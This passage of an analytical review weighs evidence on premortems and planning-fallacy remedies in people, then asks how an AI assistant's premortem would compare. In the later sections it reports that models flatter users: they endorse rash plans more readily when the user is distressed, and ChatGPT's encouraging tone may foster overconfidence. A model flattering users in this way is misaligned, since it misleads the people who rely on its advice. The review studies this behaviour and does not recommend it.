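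In the three main studies, people rated their confidence after they had the chance to act, so some of the drop seems to persist even after that chance. In the flu study, much of the drop may have disappeared once students wrote solutions. This difference may be because Gandhi's participants didn't have to write any. If so, writing solutions is what restores confidence, and being able to act on the problem isn't enough.

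The researchers also coded whether each reason was within the person's control. People who did a premortem gave a larger share of reasons outside their control. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving attribution bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The new finding is that people do this even for failures that have not happened yet.

"Bias" may be too strong a word for some of this. People who predict basketball results don't control the players' injuries, and someone who blames a wrong prediction on injuries could be entirely right. The coding shows that people give different kinds of reasons for failure and for success, but it can't show which reasons are closer to the truth. Those who imagined success may have been giving themselves too much credit. The case for calling this difference a bias is stronger with health goals, where a person's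 own behaviour matters more.

This tendency is less of a problem for a team. Klein's procedure has everyone read out reasons in turn, so if the project manager blames the suppliers, the next person can mention that the manager approves orders late. Each member may protect their own reputation, but the combined list can still cover everybody's faults. Someone who does a premortem alone has no one to supply the reasons they would prefer to leave out. Those reasons also matter most in personal plans, because the planner does nearly all the work.

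Blaming circumstances could even be harmful, because someone who decides that passing an exam is largely a matter of luck has less reason to study for it. Gandhi and colleagues found no sign that doing a premortem made people more or less likely to take action to improve their results. Three of the four studies paid people according to how well they did, which gave them a reason to act on any weakness they had found.

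This may be the most discouraging result in the trials for anyone hoping that a premortem will change what they do, but the actions on offer were fairly limited. Looking up statistics before a basketball game is a much smaller step than rearranging eighteen months of study, and a premortem might affect the larger decision without affecting the smaller one. The cadets did perform better after a premortem, though they had teammates, a trainer's course to complete and a result within about an hour. A planner could also try to counter the blame problem by requiring that at least half of the reasons concern their own behaviour, but none of the four studies tested this.

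Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer published the work in *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022. A full journal article does not appear to have followed. This is unfortunate, because the averages from the health study would help someone with a personal goal more than almost anything else in this literature.

### Which results the trials measured

The table sorts the trials by the five things people may mean when they say premortems "work". A dash means there is no reported result of that kind.

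| Trial | More reasons | Better reasons | Lower confidence | Better forecasts | Changed plan, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veinott and colleagues | – | – | Yes, then a rebound | – | – |
| Keysor and colleagues | – | – | Yes, before solutions | – | – |
| Trotman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Gallop and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – | Better changes, on paper only |
| Worst-case experiments | In one of two | – | – | – | – |
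| *Premortem light* | – | – | – | – | Better plans, fewer errors |
| Luth and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Teams took action |
| Gandhi | – | More outside the person's control | Yes | – | No difference in action |

The table has no results for forecasts. Three sets of trials, with samples from 53 people to more than 900, found that premortems lower confidence, which is probably the best-supported effect of the exercise. But lower confidence is a correction only if people had overrated the plan. The flu and password trials can't show whether they had, because both plans were hypothetical and had no outcome to compare with the students' confidence.

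Gandhi and colleagues were better placed to check whether confidence was accurate, because basketball games have results. One of their questions asked people which quarter of the participants they expected to finish in, with 1 as the lowest. Participants' actual quarters must average 2.5, whatever happens in the games. If, for example, answers averaged 3.1 without a premortem and 2.7 with one, the premortem would have reduced the group's overconfidence. Even then, some of the people who lowered their estimates would have gone on to finish in the top quarter. To find out whether the right people lost confidence, the researchers would have to compare each person's answer with that person's result, which their poster does not do.

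## Completion-time studies and records of real projects

A student's thesis, unlike a hypothetical flu plan, has a submission date that can be checked, and psychologists who study the planning fallacy have used such dates to score people's forecasts. Several of them had people imagine their own task going badly before forecasting when they would finish it, though none used Klein's procedure. Their results are better evidence than the premortem trials of whether thinking about failure makes forecasts more accurate.

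### Thesis forecasts for when everything goes badly

Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were nearing the end of an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit it, as well as dates for if everything went as well as possible and as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates, and the theses took 55.5 days on average.

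| Forecast | Average forecast (days) | Average error, early or late (days) | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 28.2 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 22.6 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 23.2 | 48.7% |

Even the students' worst-case forecasts were a week too short on average. That gap could be due to chance, but half of the students missed their own worst-case date, which should almost never happen if the date describes the worst case. Four students had still not submitted two semesters later. The averages leave them out, so the typical delay was longer than the table shows.

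Readers disagree about how the students understood the question. Some take it literally, so that the worst case is never finishing the thesis, which can't be given as a number of days. They conclude that the students either misunderstood the question or made up a number somewhat bigger than their last one. Others think the question plainly assumes that the thesis gets done and asks how long it would take if things went badly, in which case the students understood it and still guessed too low. Students who gave later worst-case dates did tend to finish later (*r* = .72), so the answers weren't arbitrary. But students may not have been willing to plan around a date they gave to satisfy an interviewer, so the result is weaker evidence about sincere worst-case thinking than people who cite it usually assume.

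Asking students for the worst case removed about two thirds of the bias but left the average size of the error unchanged. This is possible because many of the best estimates were within five or ten days of the true date, while most of the rest were far too early. If every student added two weeks to their best estimate, an estimate that had been a month too early would be off by only about two weeks, but one that had been exactly right would now be off by two weeks as well.

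A forecast like this is still useful when being late does much more harm than being early. If the exam user needs to book unpaid leave for revision, a date they will meet half the time is better than one they will meet 30% of the time. But the forecast isn't a sign that they have understood what will delay them.

Students were also overconfident. In a second study by Buehler and colleagues, they were on average 74% certain of finishing academic projects by the date they gave, but finished 37% by then.

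### Writing down what could go wrong

The thesis students gave dates without having to explain them. Their forecasts might have been more accurate if they had first described what could go wrong, because people seldom do this unprompted. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while forecasting a school project, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work and 3% about possible problems.

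Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tested this remedy in five experiments in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000). In the first, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a detailed account of how they would complete it. One group wrote a realistic account, one assumed that things would go as well as possible, and one assumed that they would go as poorly as possible. The last exercise is fairly close to a premortem done alone, although the students described an assignment going badly rather than failing completely.

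The students who wrote worst cases described almost six problems each, compared with about one problem for every two realistic accounts. They said that if events unfolded that way, they would finish 0.7 days after the deadline. When the researchers then asked when they would actually finish, their average answer was 1.4 days before the deadline, close to the 1.5 days from students who had imagined everything going well and the 1.1 days from students who had tried to be realistic. Across the three groups, students finished almost exactly at the deadline, and two thirds finished later than they had forecast.

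The students may have ignored the worst cases because they found them far-fetched, rating them 4.2 out of 10 for plausibility, compared with 8.6 for the realistic accounts. So in the second experiment the researchers asked for three different accounts without requiring any of them to be gloomy. The second and third accounts turned out gloomier anyway, though much milder than the worst cases. For the 92 students whose finishing dates the researchers could get, the third account put the finish an average of 0.94 days before the deadline, and the students actually finished an average of 0.98 days before it. But they didn't follow that account in their final forecast, which averaged 1.79 days before the deadline.

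A third experiment varied whether students wrote the best case or the worst case first. Those who began with the worst case forecast finishing 1.2 days before the deadline, while those who began with the best case and a control group who wrote nothing both forecast finishing about 2.0 days before it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Newby-Clark and colleagues treat it as no effect. But with only about 33 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from writing the worst case first.

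In the last two experiments, students wrote a story about posting their income tax return. In the optimistic version they posted it four weeks early, and in the pessimistic version they posted it on the day of the deadline. The researchers asked for some stories to be plausible and others implausible. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story forecast an earlier date than those who wrote an implausible one, but plausibility had no reliable effect on forecasts when the story was pessimistic.

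Other students then read the same stories and predicted when the writers would finish. Those who read an optimistic story predicted 21.6 days before the deadline, and those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6.4. The stories swayed readers even though they knew the writers had been told what kind to write. The pessimistic stories swayed them too far. In the cases the researchers could check, readers of these stories expected the return to be finished about six days before the deadline, but the writers had finished it more than 13 days before.

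Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to dismiss bad scenarios about their own tasks because they want to finish early and believe they can deal with whatever comes up, such as by borrowing a friend's computer if theirs crashes. The experiments also fit another explanation. Writers may have discounted the stories because they knew many things about their own month that the stories left out, while readers may have relied on them because they had little else to go on. But the writers were too optimistic on average, so their extra knowledge can't fully justify their predictions.

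These findings seem to conflict with the explanation effect, in which explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much control people have over the outcome. They cite studies in which people did change their forecasts after explaining an unwanted election result or an unsuccessful job search, which people control less than their own coursework. If they are right, a premortem may work worst on the causes of failure that the planner can control most. The user preparing for an exam might accept that an unusually hard exam could make the plan fail, but dismiss a story about missed study sessions because they are sure they would catch up.

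The wider evidence is mixed. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, cite research where people predicted longer completion times after focusing on potential obstacles, and two other papers where such prompts made no difference. Students studied by Sanna and Schwarz also became less optimistic about their studying after listing three reasons for doing poorly. Three brief reasons may be easier to take seriously than a long story of disaster, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

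Looking for more risks may even make forecasts worse. Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* reports four experiments that randomly assigned software professionals to spend more or less effort identifying risks before making an estimate. Developers in Ukraine, Vietnam and Poland estimated the work needed to build a piece of software, and project managers in Norway judged a project's chance of success. All four supported the hypothesis that more risk identification leads to more optimism.

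Jørgensen offers several possible reasons. Searching for risks may make people feel more in control of them. People also tend to name the most serious risks first, so someone who keeps going has a trivial risk in mind when they make the estimate. However, Jørgensen deliberately chose simple software with no hidden complexities, so a longer search was unlikely to uncover anything important. On a complicated project it might uncover a great deal, and Jørgensen still recommends thorough work on risks. Someone using a premortem to improve a forecast could go back to the two or three most serious reasons before making the estimate, instead of making it straight after listing the last few.

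### Planning backwards from the goal

Backward planning is easy to confuse with a premortem because both begin at the end of a project. Backward planners picture the task successfully finished, ask what they must do just before that, and continue in reverse order until they reach the present. The exam user would start with sitting the exam, then go back to the final practice papers, the start of revision and the end of the sixth module. In a premortem, they would instead assume that the plan had failed and explain why.

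Wiese and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical tests of backward planning. In each of four experiments, some people planned backwards, some planned forwards, and some received no instruction about direction. The first two experiments used imaginary tasks. Students who planned backwards for a dinner date expected to be ready 31 minutes early, compared with 43 to 45 minutes for the others. For a 12-page paper, they expected to finish 2.3 days before the deadline, compared with 3.4 to 3.8 days. In the third experiment, students planned their own real projects, and the gap was again about a day.

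Wiese and colleagues compared forecasts with reported finishing times only in their fourth experiment. They recruited 187 people online who had a project due within two weeks, and 125 of them later reported that they had finished it. The backward planners forecast that they would finish 2.8 days before the deadline and finished 2.6 days before it, so their forecasts were almost unbiased. The forward planners forecast 3.9 days and finished 2.0 days early, and those given no instructions forecast 3.0 days and finished 1.8 days early.

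Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to more cautious forecasts, but their averages suggest that forecasts account for only about half of the improvement. The backward planners forecast finishing about 0.7 days later than the other two groups combined, and they actually finished about 0.75 days earlier. Among the people who finished, neither difference was statistically significant on its own. Either planning backwards helped people get the work done, which would be a more valuable result than the one the researchers claim, or the groups differed by chance and the method's effect on bias is smaller than it looks. Participants also reported their own finishing dates, and the analysis leaves out everyone who hadn't finished, who probably included some of the worst forecasters.

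It is also doubtful that backward planning works by making people think about obstacles. Backward planners expected more difficulty in the two experiments with imaginary tasks, but not in the two with real projects, even though their forecasts were later there too. Wiese and colleagues report an increase in anticipated obstacles when all four experiments are pooled. But their pooled analysis lists nearly the same effect sizes for the first and fourth experiments on all six measures. This doesn't fit the separate results and looks like a copying error.

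Wiese and colleagues discuss anchoring as a simpler possible explanation. People's estimates tend to stay close to the number they start from, and backward planners start from the deadline. The researchers doubt that anchoring explains the whole effect, because the planners worked through every step before making a forecast. If it explains much of the effect, the method would help mainly with tasks that people finish close to a deadline. It would do little for the exam user, whose exam date is fixed and whose main uncertainty is whether they will pass.

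### The Savannah River records

The completion-time studies mostly concern small tasks that take days or weeks. A field record for large projects comes from the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear site where staff began using premortems shortly after Klein's 2007 article. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) reviews 39 of these sessions, in which teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, with a range from 11 to 60. A session lasted about three hours, including time to work out how to handle each risk.

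The procedure follows Klein's closely, with some additions. The facilitator describes a failure so bad that team members avoid each other's eyes in the street. Teams may invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge its assumptions. After the premortem, the team goes through the work activity by activity, from design to start-up, looking for risks it missed in the session.

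Of the 425 risks that reached project registers, the lists teams use to track risks, 313 (74%) came from premortems and 112 from the later reviews. EFCOG concludes that premortems identify the "vast majority" of risks and do so far more efficiently than other techniques.

The 74% depends partly on the order of the two exercises. The premortem came first, so it was credited with every risk that both methods would have found. Suppose the two methods were equally good, and each would find 300 of the 425 risks on its own. The one used first would still be credited with 71% of the risks and the other with 29%. To compare the methods fairly, the site would have needed some teams to do the activity review first, or two separate teams to examine the same project.

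EFCOG found similar proportions of major, moderate and low risks in the premortems and the later reviews. The later reviews had better-informed teams and guide lists to work from, so a team that stopped after the premortem would probably have missed some serious problems.

EFCOG states that other methods identify a fraction as many risks, but it gives no figures for them and has no comparison group. It also does not report which of the listed risks later occurred, or whether any team changed its cost or schedule forecast after a session. Savannah River had been running premortems for almost eight years, so some of the projects had presumably finished. Comparing their final costs with the original estimates would have been far more informative than counting risks.

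The review's source is another reason for caution, since EFCOG's members use the method themselves and the named contact is the risk manager at the Savannah River contractor. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and they are decent evidence that busy engineering teams will do a premortem and can fill most of a risk register in an afternoon. But they aren't evidence that the projects' forecasts became more realistic.

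### Using the base rate instead

Someone who lists causes of failure can allow only for the causes they think of. They also have to judge how likely each one is and how much time it would add, and people can easily write down a problem and then allow no time for it, as Newby-Clark and colleagues' students did. A base rate avoids both difficulties. If similar projects took 40% longer than planned, that figure already includes delays from illness, broken equipment and lazy weekends, whether or not anyone can name the causes.

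A premortem might lead the exam user to add three weeks for spring overtime. Checking how long their past courses took could lead to a bigger change than any single cause on their list would. If those courses typically took 40% longer than planned, six modules at two months each would take 16.8 months instead of 12, leaving just over a month for revision instead of six.

Buehler and colleagues tested a version of this with 123 students, who had to complete a one-hour computer tutorial within one or two weeks. A control group forecast when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described a plausible way that could happen. The computer recorded when each student finished.

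| Before forecasting, students | Average forecast (days) | Actual time (days) | Average error, early or late (days) | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing extra | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Students who only recalled their past record acknowledged that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but their forecasts were about as optimistic as everyone else's. The bias disappeared only when they had to connect that record to the current task. This suggests that a user who asks for a base rate, reads it and moves on to the schedule may get little from it.

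The third group also wrote a scenario in which they finished later than they hoped, so the scenario, rather than the base rate, could have made them more cautious. Newby-Clark and colleagues' later experiments count against this explanation, because students in them wrote pessimistic scenarios without consulting their past and their forecasts didn't change. Comparing separate experiments is a rough method, but it suggests that the past record contributed to the third group's caution.

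As with the worst-case thesis forecasts, the average error didn't shrink. One reason is that the students' records were a poor guide to this task. They normally finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial nearly four days before, perhaps because it took only an hour. Students who based their predictions on their usual pattern would have been much too pessimistic. The usefulness of a base rate depends on how closely the past cases resemble the present one, so the exam user's record on short online courses may not help much in predicting a professional exam.

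Planners of large public works use a formal version called reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on the range of outcomes of comparable past projects. Park reports in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the United Kingdom made it mandatory for major projects in 2003, but that it has not caught on in the United States. Wiese and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced time and cost overruns in large construction projects, though they add that planners can rarely identify comparable projects so easily. Park also points out that the method was designed to correct honest mistakes, while officials may also understate costs on purpose to get a project approved. The exam user has no such motive, but may well have trouble finding out how many people with full-time jobs pass the exam on an eighteen-month schedule.

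A base rate also doesn't show what to change. A user who learns that their courses run 40% late knows how much slack to allow, but not whether to cut overtime, start the practice papers sooner or choose an easier module first. A premortem could help with some of these decisions, particularly if the user takes the reasons from what delayed them last time.

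## What the human findings predict for a premortem written by an assistant

A premortem might help people by freeing them to voice doubts, having them look for problems by assuming the plan has failed, combining what different people know, drawing on what planners know about their own habits, or changing planners' minds because they do the reasoning themselves. Most of these depend at least partly on something an assistant writing the premortem lacks, such as the user's memory of what delayed their last plan. The results for people therefore apply to an assistant's premortem only to the extent that the mechanism behind them still works.

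### Doubts that people keep to themselves

A premortem lets people speak up without being penalized, and it may also put pressure on them to contribute. McDermott first took part in one as a new graduate at Klein's company, and remembers feeling pressure to offer an insight that would justify being in the room. A model has no job to protect or colleagues to impress, so it faces neither the penalty for speaking up nor the pressure to contribute.

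What the model knows about the project probably matters more. In another of Klein's examples, a senior executive in a premortem said that a research project had failed because there was too little time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review. Nobody had mentioned this time constraint in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. An assistant could have caught the problem only if it had access to the company's calendar, in which case it might not have needed a premortem.

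Asking for a premortem could still change an assistant's answer by offsetting flattery, because the agreeable answer is yes when a user asks whether a plan is good, but a list of faults when they ask why it failed. The amount of flattery varies, however. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models on rash decisions, such as quitting a job to write full time on earnings of about $75 a month. Average endorsement was 12 out of 100 when the models received only the facts, and 31 after a longer conversation with a distressed user. If that pattern is general, a premortem has little flattery to remove when the exam user asks calmly, and more when they are pleading for reassurance.

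### A search that starts from certain failure

Someone on a team may feel silly or disloyal describing the collapse of a project that began that morning, but a model can continue from a statement of failure as readily as from any other. The premortem prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), for example, is set a year in the future, when the event "has definitely not occurred". But the best-known benefit of treating failure as certain is that people list more reasons for it, and a user can get a longer list from a model just by asking for one.

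Something like the explanation effect may also lower the model's estimate of success, whatever the plan. In their third experiment, Hirt and Markman gave 115 baseball fans reports on the seven teams in a division. Fans who then explained an imagined first-place finish by the Montreal Expos gave the team a 69% chance of finishing first, compared with 46% from fans who explained nothing. If an assistant writes a failure story before estimating the chance of success, it makes the estimate with that story in its context, so the estimate could similarly shift toward the explained outcome, which here is failure.

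Implausible stories had little effect in that experiment. Some fans then explained a first-place finish by the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, and still gave the Expos a 64% chance. Explaining a win by a more plausible rival lowered the figure to between 45% and 51%. If an assistant takes "failed spectacularly" literally and blames the failure on something implausible, such as a cyberattack on the exam board, the user may stay as confident as before.

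### Generic reasons and facts from the user

A model told that a plan failed will find causes for good and bad plans alike. This limits what its reasons can tell the user, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of success afterwards = odds of success before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the share of succeeding plans for which the evidence would appear, divided by the share of failing plans for which it would. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the exam user gives their plan a 0.70 chance of success, which is odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Suppose also that an assistant could write a convincing story about overtime for 98% of plans that will fail and 95% of plans that will succeed. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.98, or 0.97, so the odds fall to 2.26 and the chance to 0.69. The user should therefore barely change their estimate, even if the story is persuasive.

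Suppose the assistant asks whether the user missed planned study hours last month. If the answer is yes for 60% of plans that fail and 20% of plans that succeed, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.60, or one third. The odds of success fall to 0.78, and the probability to about 0.44.

If the user answers no, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.40, or 2, and the chance rises to 0.82. A useful question must be able to raise confidence as well as lower it. If a user can tell in advance that a premortem will make them less confident, whatever the plan, the drop isn't a response to anything they learned about that plan.

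The calculation assumes that the 0.70 already reflected everything the user knew, so it doesn't apply if they had forgotten about overtime. In that case, a generic reminder would be a good reason to reconsider the estimate. Such reminders might be the most useful thing a generic list can provide, but a checklist could provide them too.

A model might also pick out the reasons that matter most for a particular plan. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They had models forecast the same events many times and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to name the cruxes in advance, then grouped similar cruxes. Across 59 college basketball games, 13% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with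 the 39% expected if the "predicted" and "actual" labels were shuffled at random.

For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, which could be true of almost any game. One actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers against a particular opponent ten days earlier. Asking for more specific cruxes didn't increase the overlap between the predicted and actual ones, so vagueness wasn't the only problem.

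A crux in this sense is something the model's forecasts disagree about, which may not be what decides the game. Most of the forecasts also came from small models. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an assistant's first list as a guide to what would change its own forecast. Reber and colleagues recommend comparing many forecasts instead. The exam user could ask for five separate forecasts of the plan, see where they disagree, and then supply the missing facts. The researchers leave open whether this works for open-ended plans.

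### Habits and constraints that only the planner knows

Someone planning alone has evidence that an assistant lacks, such as the missed study hours, but doesn't always use it. Gandhi's participants tended to blame imagined failures on things outside their control. An assistant has no self-image to protect, and if the exam user pastes in a study log, it can point out that they have skipped every Tuesday since August. It may therefore be best for the user to supply the record and the assistant to draw the unflattering conclusion.

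This predicts that an assistant's premortem will improve a lot when it has a record of past failures to work from. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Their agent criticised its plans before acting on them, and about two thirds of the resulting gain disappeared when they removed a list of errors drawn from earlier attempts. This fits the idea that criticism needs information to work from, but the agents were mostly looking things up online, so the size of the effect is little evidence about study plans.

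The user has to be willing to share the record, and the record has to be accurate. If a student logs the hours they meant to study instead of the hours they studied, the assistant will overestimate how much they study when it writes the premortem.

### Independent views

A team premortem combines people's knowledge in two ways. Each member can add facts that the others lack, and errors in separate estimates partly cancel out, as with the coins in the jar. How much they cancel depends on how far people make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* estimates all have the same variance, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, then:

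variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

For example, with nine people and no correlation, the typical error (the square root of the variance) falls to a third of its original size. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 91%, and adding more people could never get it below 89%.

Asking one assistant nine times, or asking it to play nine members of a team, is probably closer to the second case. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study never measured how similar people's answers would be, and that its test for similarity was easy to pass.

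*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds that models' answers are more alike than people's in every language tested. Average similarity was 0.86 between answers from the same model, 0.75 between answers from different models, and about 0.66 between answers from different people. These figures measure similar wording rather than shared error, so they can't go into the formula. They do suggest that a second model would add more variety than a second answer from the same model, and that another person would add still more. A friend who passed the exam while working full time would probably help the user more than a ninth list.

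An assistant's premortem can add or remove sources of knowledge, depending on what it replaces. A team that uses one instead of running its own premortem loses several sources, while the exam user, who was going to plan alone, gains one.

### Reading reasons instead of producing them

Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compare the reasons students gave for why a plan failed with the reasons GPT-4 gave for the same plan. They describe having people generate the reasons as part of what makes a premortem work. If generating them is essential, reading a model's list would affect a person less than coming up with the same list themselves.

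A 1994 study by Koehler, which Hirt and Markman cite, provides some support for this. People who formed their own hypotheses before predicting considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who only evaluated ones they were given. Knowledge may also protect people from being swayed. Among the fans who explained only the Expos' win, those who knew more about baseball gave the team a lower chance (*r* = −.41). The exam user knows far more about their own life than the assistant does, so a story about their spring may not sway them much.

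In the tax-return experiments, people who read a pessimistic story changed their predictions, but people who wrote one did not. The readers' result may not apply to the exam user, because those readers were predicting somebody else's behaviour. The exam user is reading about their own, and has the same motive to dismiss bad news that the writers had.

Producing the reasons may also help later. Klein claims that a premortem makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble. Someone who wrote in October "I stopped studying after a bad week in March" might recognise that week when it comes. They have more reason to remember the sentence than someone who only skimmed it, although an assistant could send a reminder.

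### The best case for the assistant

An assistant also has advantages over most planners. It hasn't spent months on the plan, it has learned from accounts of many failed plans, and it will describe a humiliating failure without hesitation. If planners mainly lack detachment and general knowledge, an assistant's premortem could work better than their own.

The strongest evidence for this comes from a forecasting tournament that Felipe Csaszar and colleagues describe in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026). Models, 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBA training ranked 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for the people and reached 0.74 for the best model, which put nearly four out of five pairs of projects in the right order. Adding human judgements to the models'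 predictions made them less accurate. In Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament*, Csaszar attributes the models' advantage to how much they have read and how much attention they can give each project.

So models can tell promising plans from weak ones, at least when the plans are pitched publicly. However, they did it by comparing projects, which isn't part of a premortem. The managers were also outsiders to the projects, while the exam user has private information that could improve a model's forecast. The tournament supports asking an assistant to compare the eighteen-month schedule with a slower one more than it supports asking why the eighteen-month schedule failed.

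The claim that a model has no stake in the plan is also weaker when the same model wrote the plan. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on factual questions. The model changed its answer 18% of the time when the prompt included its first answer, and 43% of the time when it didn't. Newer models may behave differently, but the exam user can easily avoid the problem by pasting the schedule into a new conversation without mentioning who wrote it.

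### Lower confidence and better judgement

Suppose the exam user is choosing between the eighteen-month schedule and a two-year one, and gives each a 0.70 chance of success, when the true chances are 0.40 for the faster schedule and 0.75 for the slower one. The ratings are off by 0.30 and 0.05, so the mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.0025)/2, or about 0.046.

| Ratings | Eighteen months (true chance 0.40) | Two years (true chance 0.75) | Mean squared error |
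|---|---|---|---|
| Before the premortem | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.046 |
| Both cut by 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.031 |
| Only the weak plan cut | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.0025 |

Cutting both ratings by 0.15 leaves errors of 0.15 and 0.20, for a mean squared error of (0.0225 + 0.04)/2, or about 0.031. That is a third lower, but the sound plan's rating is now off by 20 points instead of 5, and the user still has no reason to prefer that plan. Cutting both ratings by any other equal amount would hardly do better, because the remaining error comes from treating two different plans as the same.

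Cutting only the weak plan's rating to 0.45 leaves both ratings off by 0.05 and lowers the mean squared error to 0.0025. The user would now choose the slower schedule. Average confidence falls by less than with the equal cut (0.125 instead of 0.15), so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much a premortem has helped.

These differences would be hard to detect in practice, because researchers observe only whether each plan succeeded, not its true chance of success. The expected Brier scores for the three rows are 0.260, 0.245 and 0.216. With outcomes this noisy, a study would need many plans to distinguish a premortem that identifies the weak ones from one that makes people more pessimistic about all of them.

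### Predictions

The plan's text should improve most reliably, because checking for faults in advance seems to help models write plans. In *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans that a computer can execute, GPT-5.4's plans had about 1.5 fewer failures each when its prompt included structured checks to make before planning. Without facts from the user, though, an assistant will probably make much the same changes to sound and weak schedules, such as adding spare weeks that the sound ones may not need. If users provide a study log or a work calendar, the changes should differ more between users and match their constraints better.

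After writing a premortem, the model should give the plan a lower probability of success, and the drop should be about the same for plans that later succeed as for plans that later fail. A simple test is to ask the same model to imagine that the plan succeeded and explain why. If the probability then rises by about as much as it fell, the model is responding to the instruction rather than to the plan. Facts from the user and a base rate should help the model tell good plans from bad ones more than the failure story does.

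The user's belief should change less than if they had written the premortem themselves, unless a reason in it matches something they already suspected. Answering a question about last month's study hours should affect them more than reading a paragraph about study habits. As in the flu study, their confidence will probably recover once they have solutions to read, and it may end up higher than it started. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that input from a model made people's answers more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. The most likely result for the exam user is a somewhat better schedule, a lower estimate from the assistant, and about as much confidence about passing as before.

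## Interviews and benchmarks that look for optimism in AI plans

These predictions assume that an assistant's first plan is too optimistic. The exam user's schedule is too optimistic, but it is an invented example, and there is less evidence than one might expect about the plans real assistants write. In one study, researchers interviewed people about their assistants' plans. Researchers have also built benchmarks, which are sets of test questions given to many models, to look for optimism in the models' estimates. The most direct attempt, OptimismBench, uses a score that does not measure optimism.

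### Fourteen people planning with ChatGPT

In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) interviewed 14 people aged 20 to over 80 while they planned a task with ChatGPT. They recruited half through Reddit and half through university mailing lists and professional networks. Most participants already used ChatGPT several times a day. Each session lasted about two hours. The researchers supplied a free account with its memory turned off, so ChatGPT's only information about each participant was what they typed during the session.

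Six people planned for personal goals, such as losing weight, managing anxiety about a dissertation or getting on better with a girlfriend. Five planned work or learning projects, including filmmaking, microfinance and becoming a health influencer. The other three planned a trip to Japan, a trip to Yellowstone and a birthday party, which isn't really a long-term task. The participant most like the exam user wanted a weekly schedule for study and exercise.

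Participants could write their own prompts or use three templates. With the first template, they described their situation and asked for a plan. With the second, they asked for a weekly or step-by-step version of one part, and with the third, they added a preference and asked for a revision. Five people used only the templates, three wrote all their own prompts, and six combined the two. None of the templates included a question about what might go wrong or how likely the plan was to work.

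People liked having a big goal divided into small steps, but they often found the plans generic and idealised. The participant with the study schedule complained that it was "not real-life enough" and said plans should be realistic about free time. She or he had asked for a "realistic" schedule, so putting the word in the prompt evidently wasn't enough. Another participant was going to arrive at night but got an itinerary that assumed daytime. The would-be health influencer said ChatGPT would be more believable if it complimented people less.

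Most of these complaints are about missing facts, and a plan can be unrealistic without being especially optimistic. The study's design made missing facts more likely, because ChatGPT had no memory of the participants and the first template gave it very little information. One participant who got a vague plan for Japan remedied this by telling ChatGPT to ask more detailed questions, which it did before writing a day-by-day itinerary. The exam user could do the same before trying a premortem.

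In their discussion, Wang and Liu go further than their participants did, arguing that ChatGPT's encouraging tone hid signs of possible failure and "fostered overconfidence" in its plans. They inferred this without asking participants how likely their plans were to succeed or following any plan to see how it turned out, so they could not tell whether anyone's confidence was too high. Some remarks do suggest that confidence rose. One person felt confident because ChatGPT was "guiding me", and another took its answers as confirmation that the goal was achievable. But the comment about compliments suggests that flattery can also make people trust the advice less.

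Interviews are also a poor way to find this kind of overconfidence, because people who complain that a plan is unrealistic have already noticed the problem. Someone fooled by an idealised plan would probably say it looks great.

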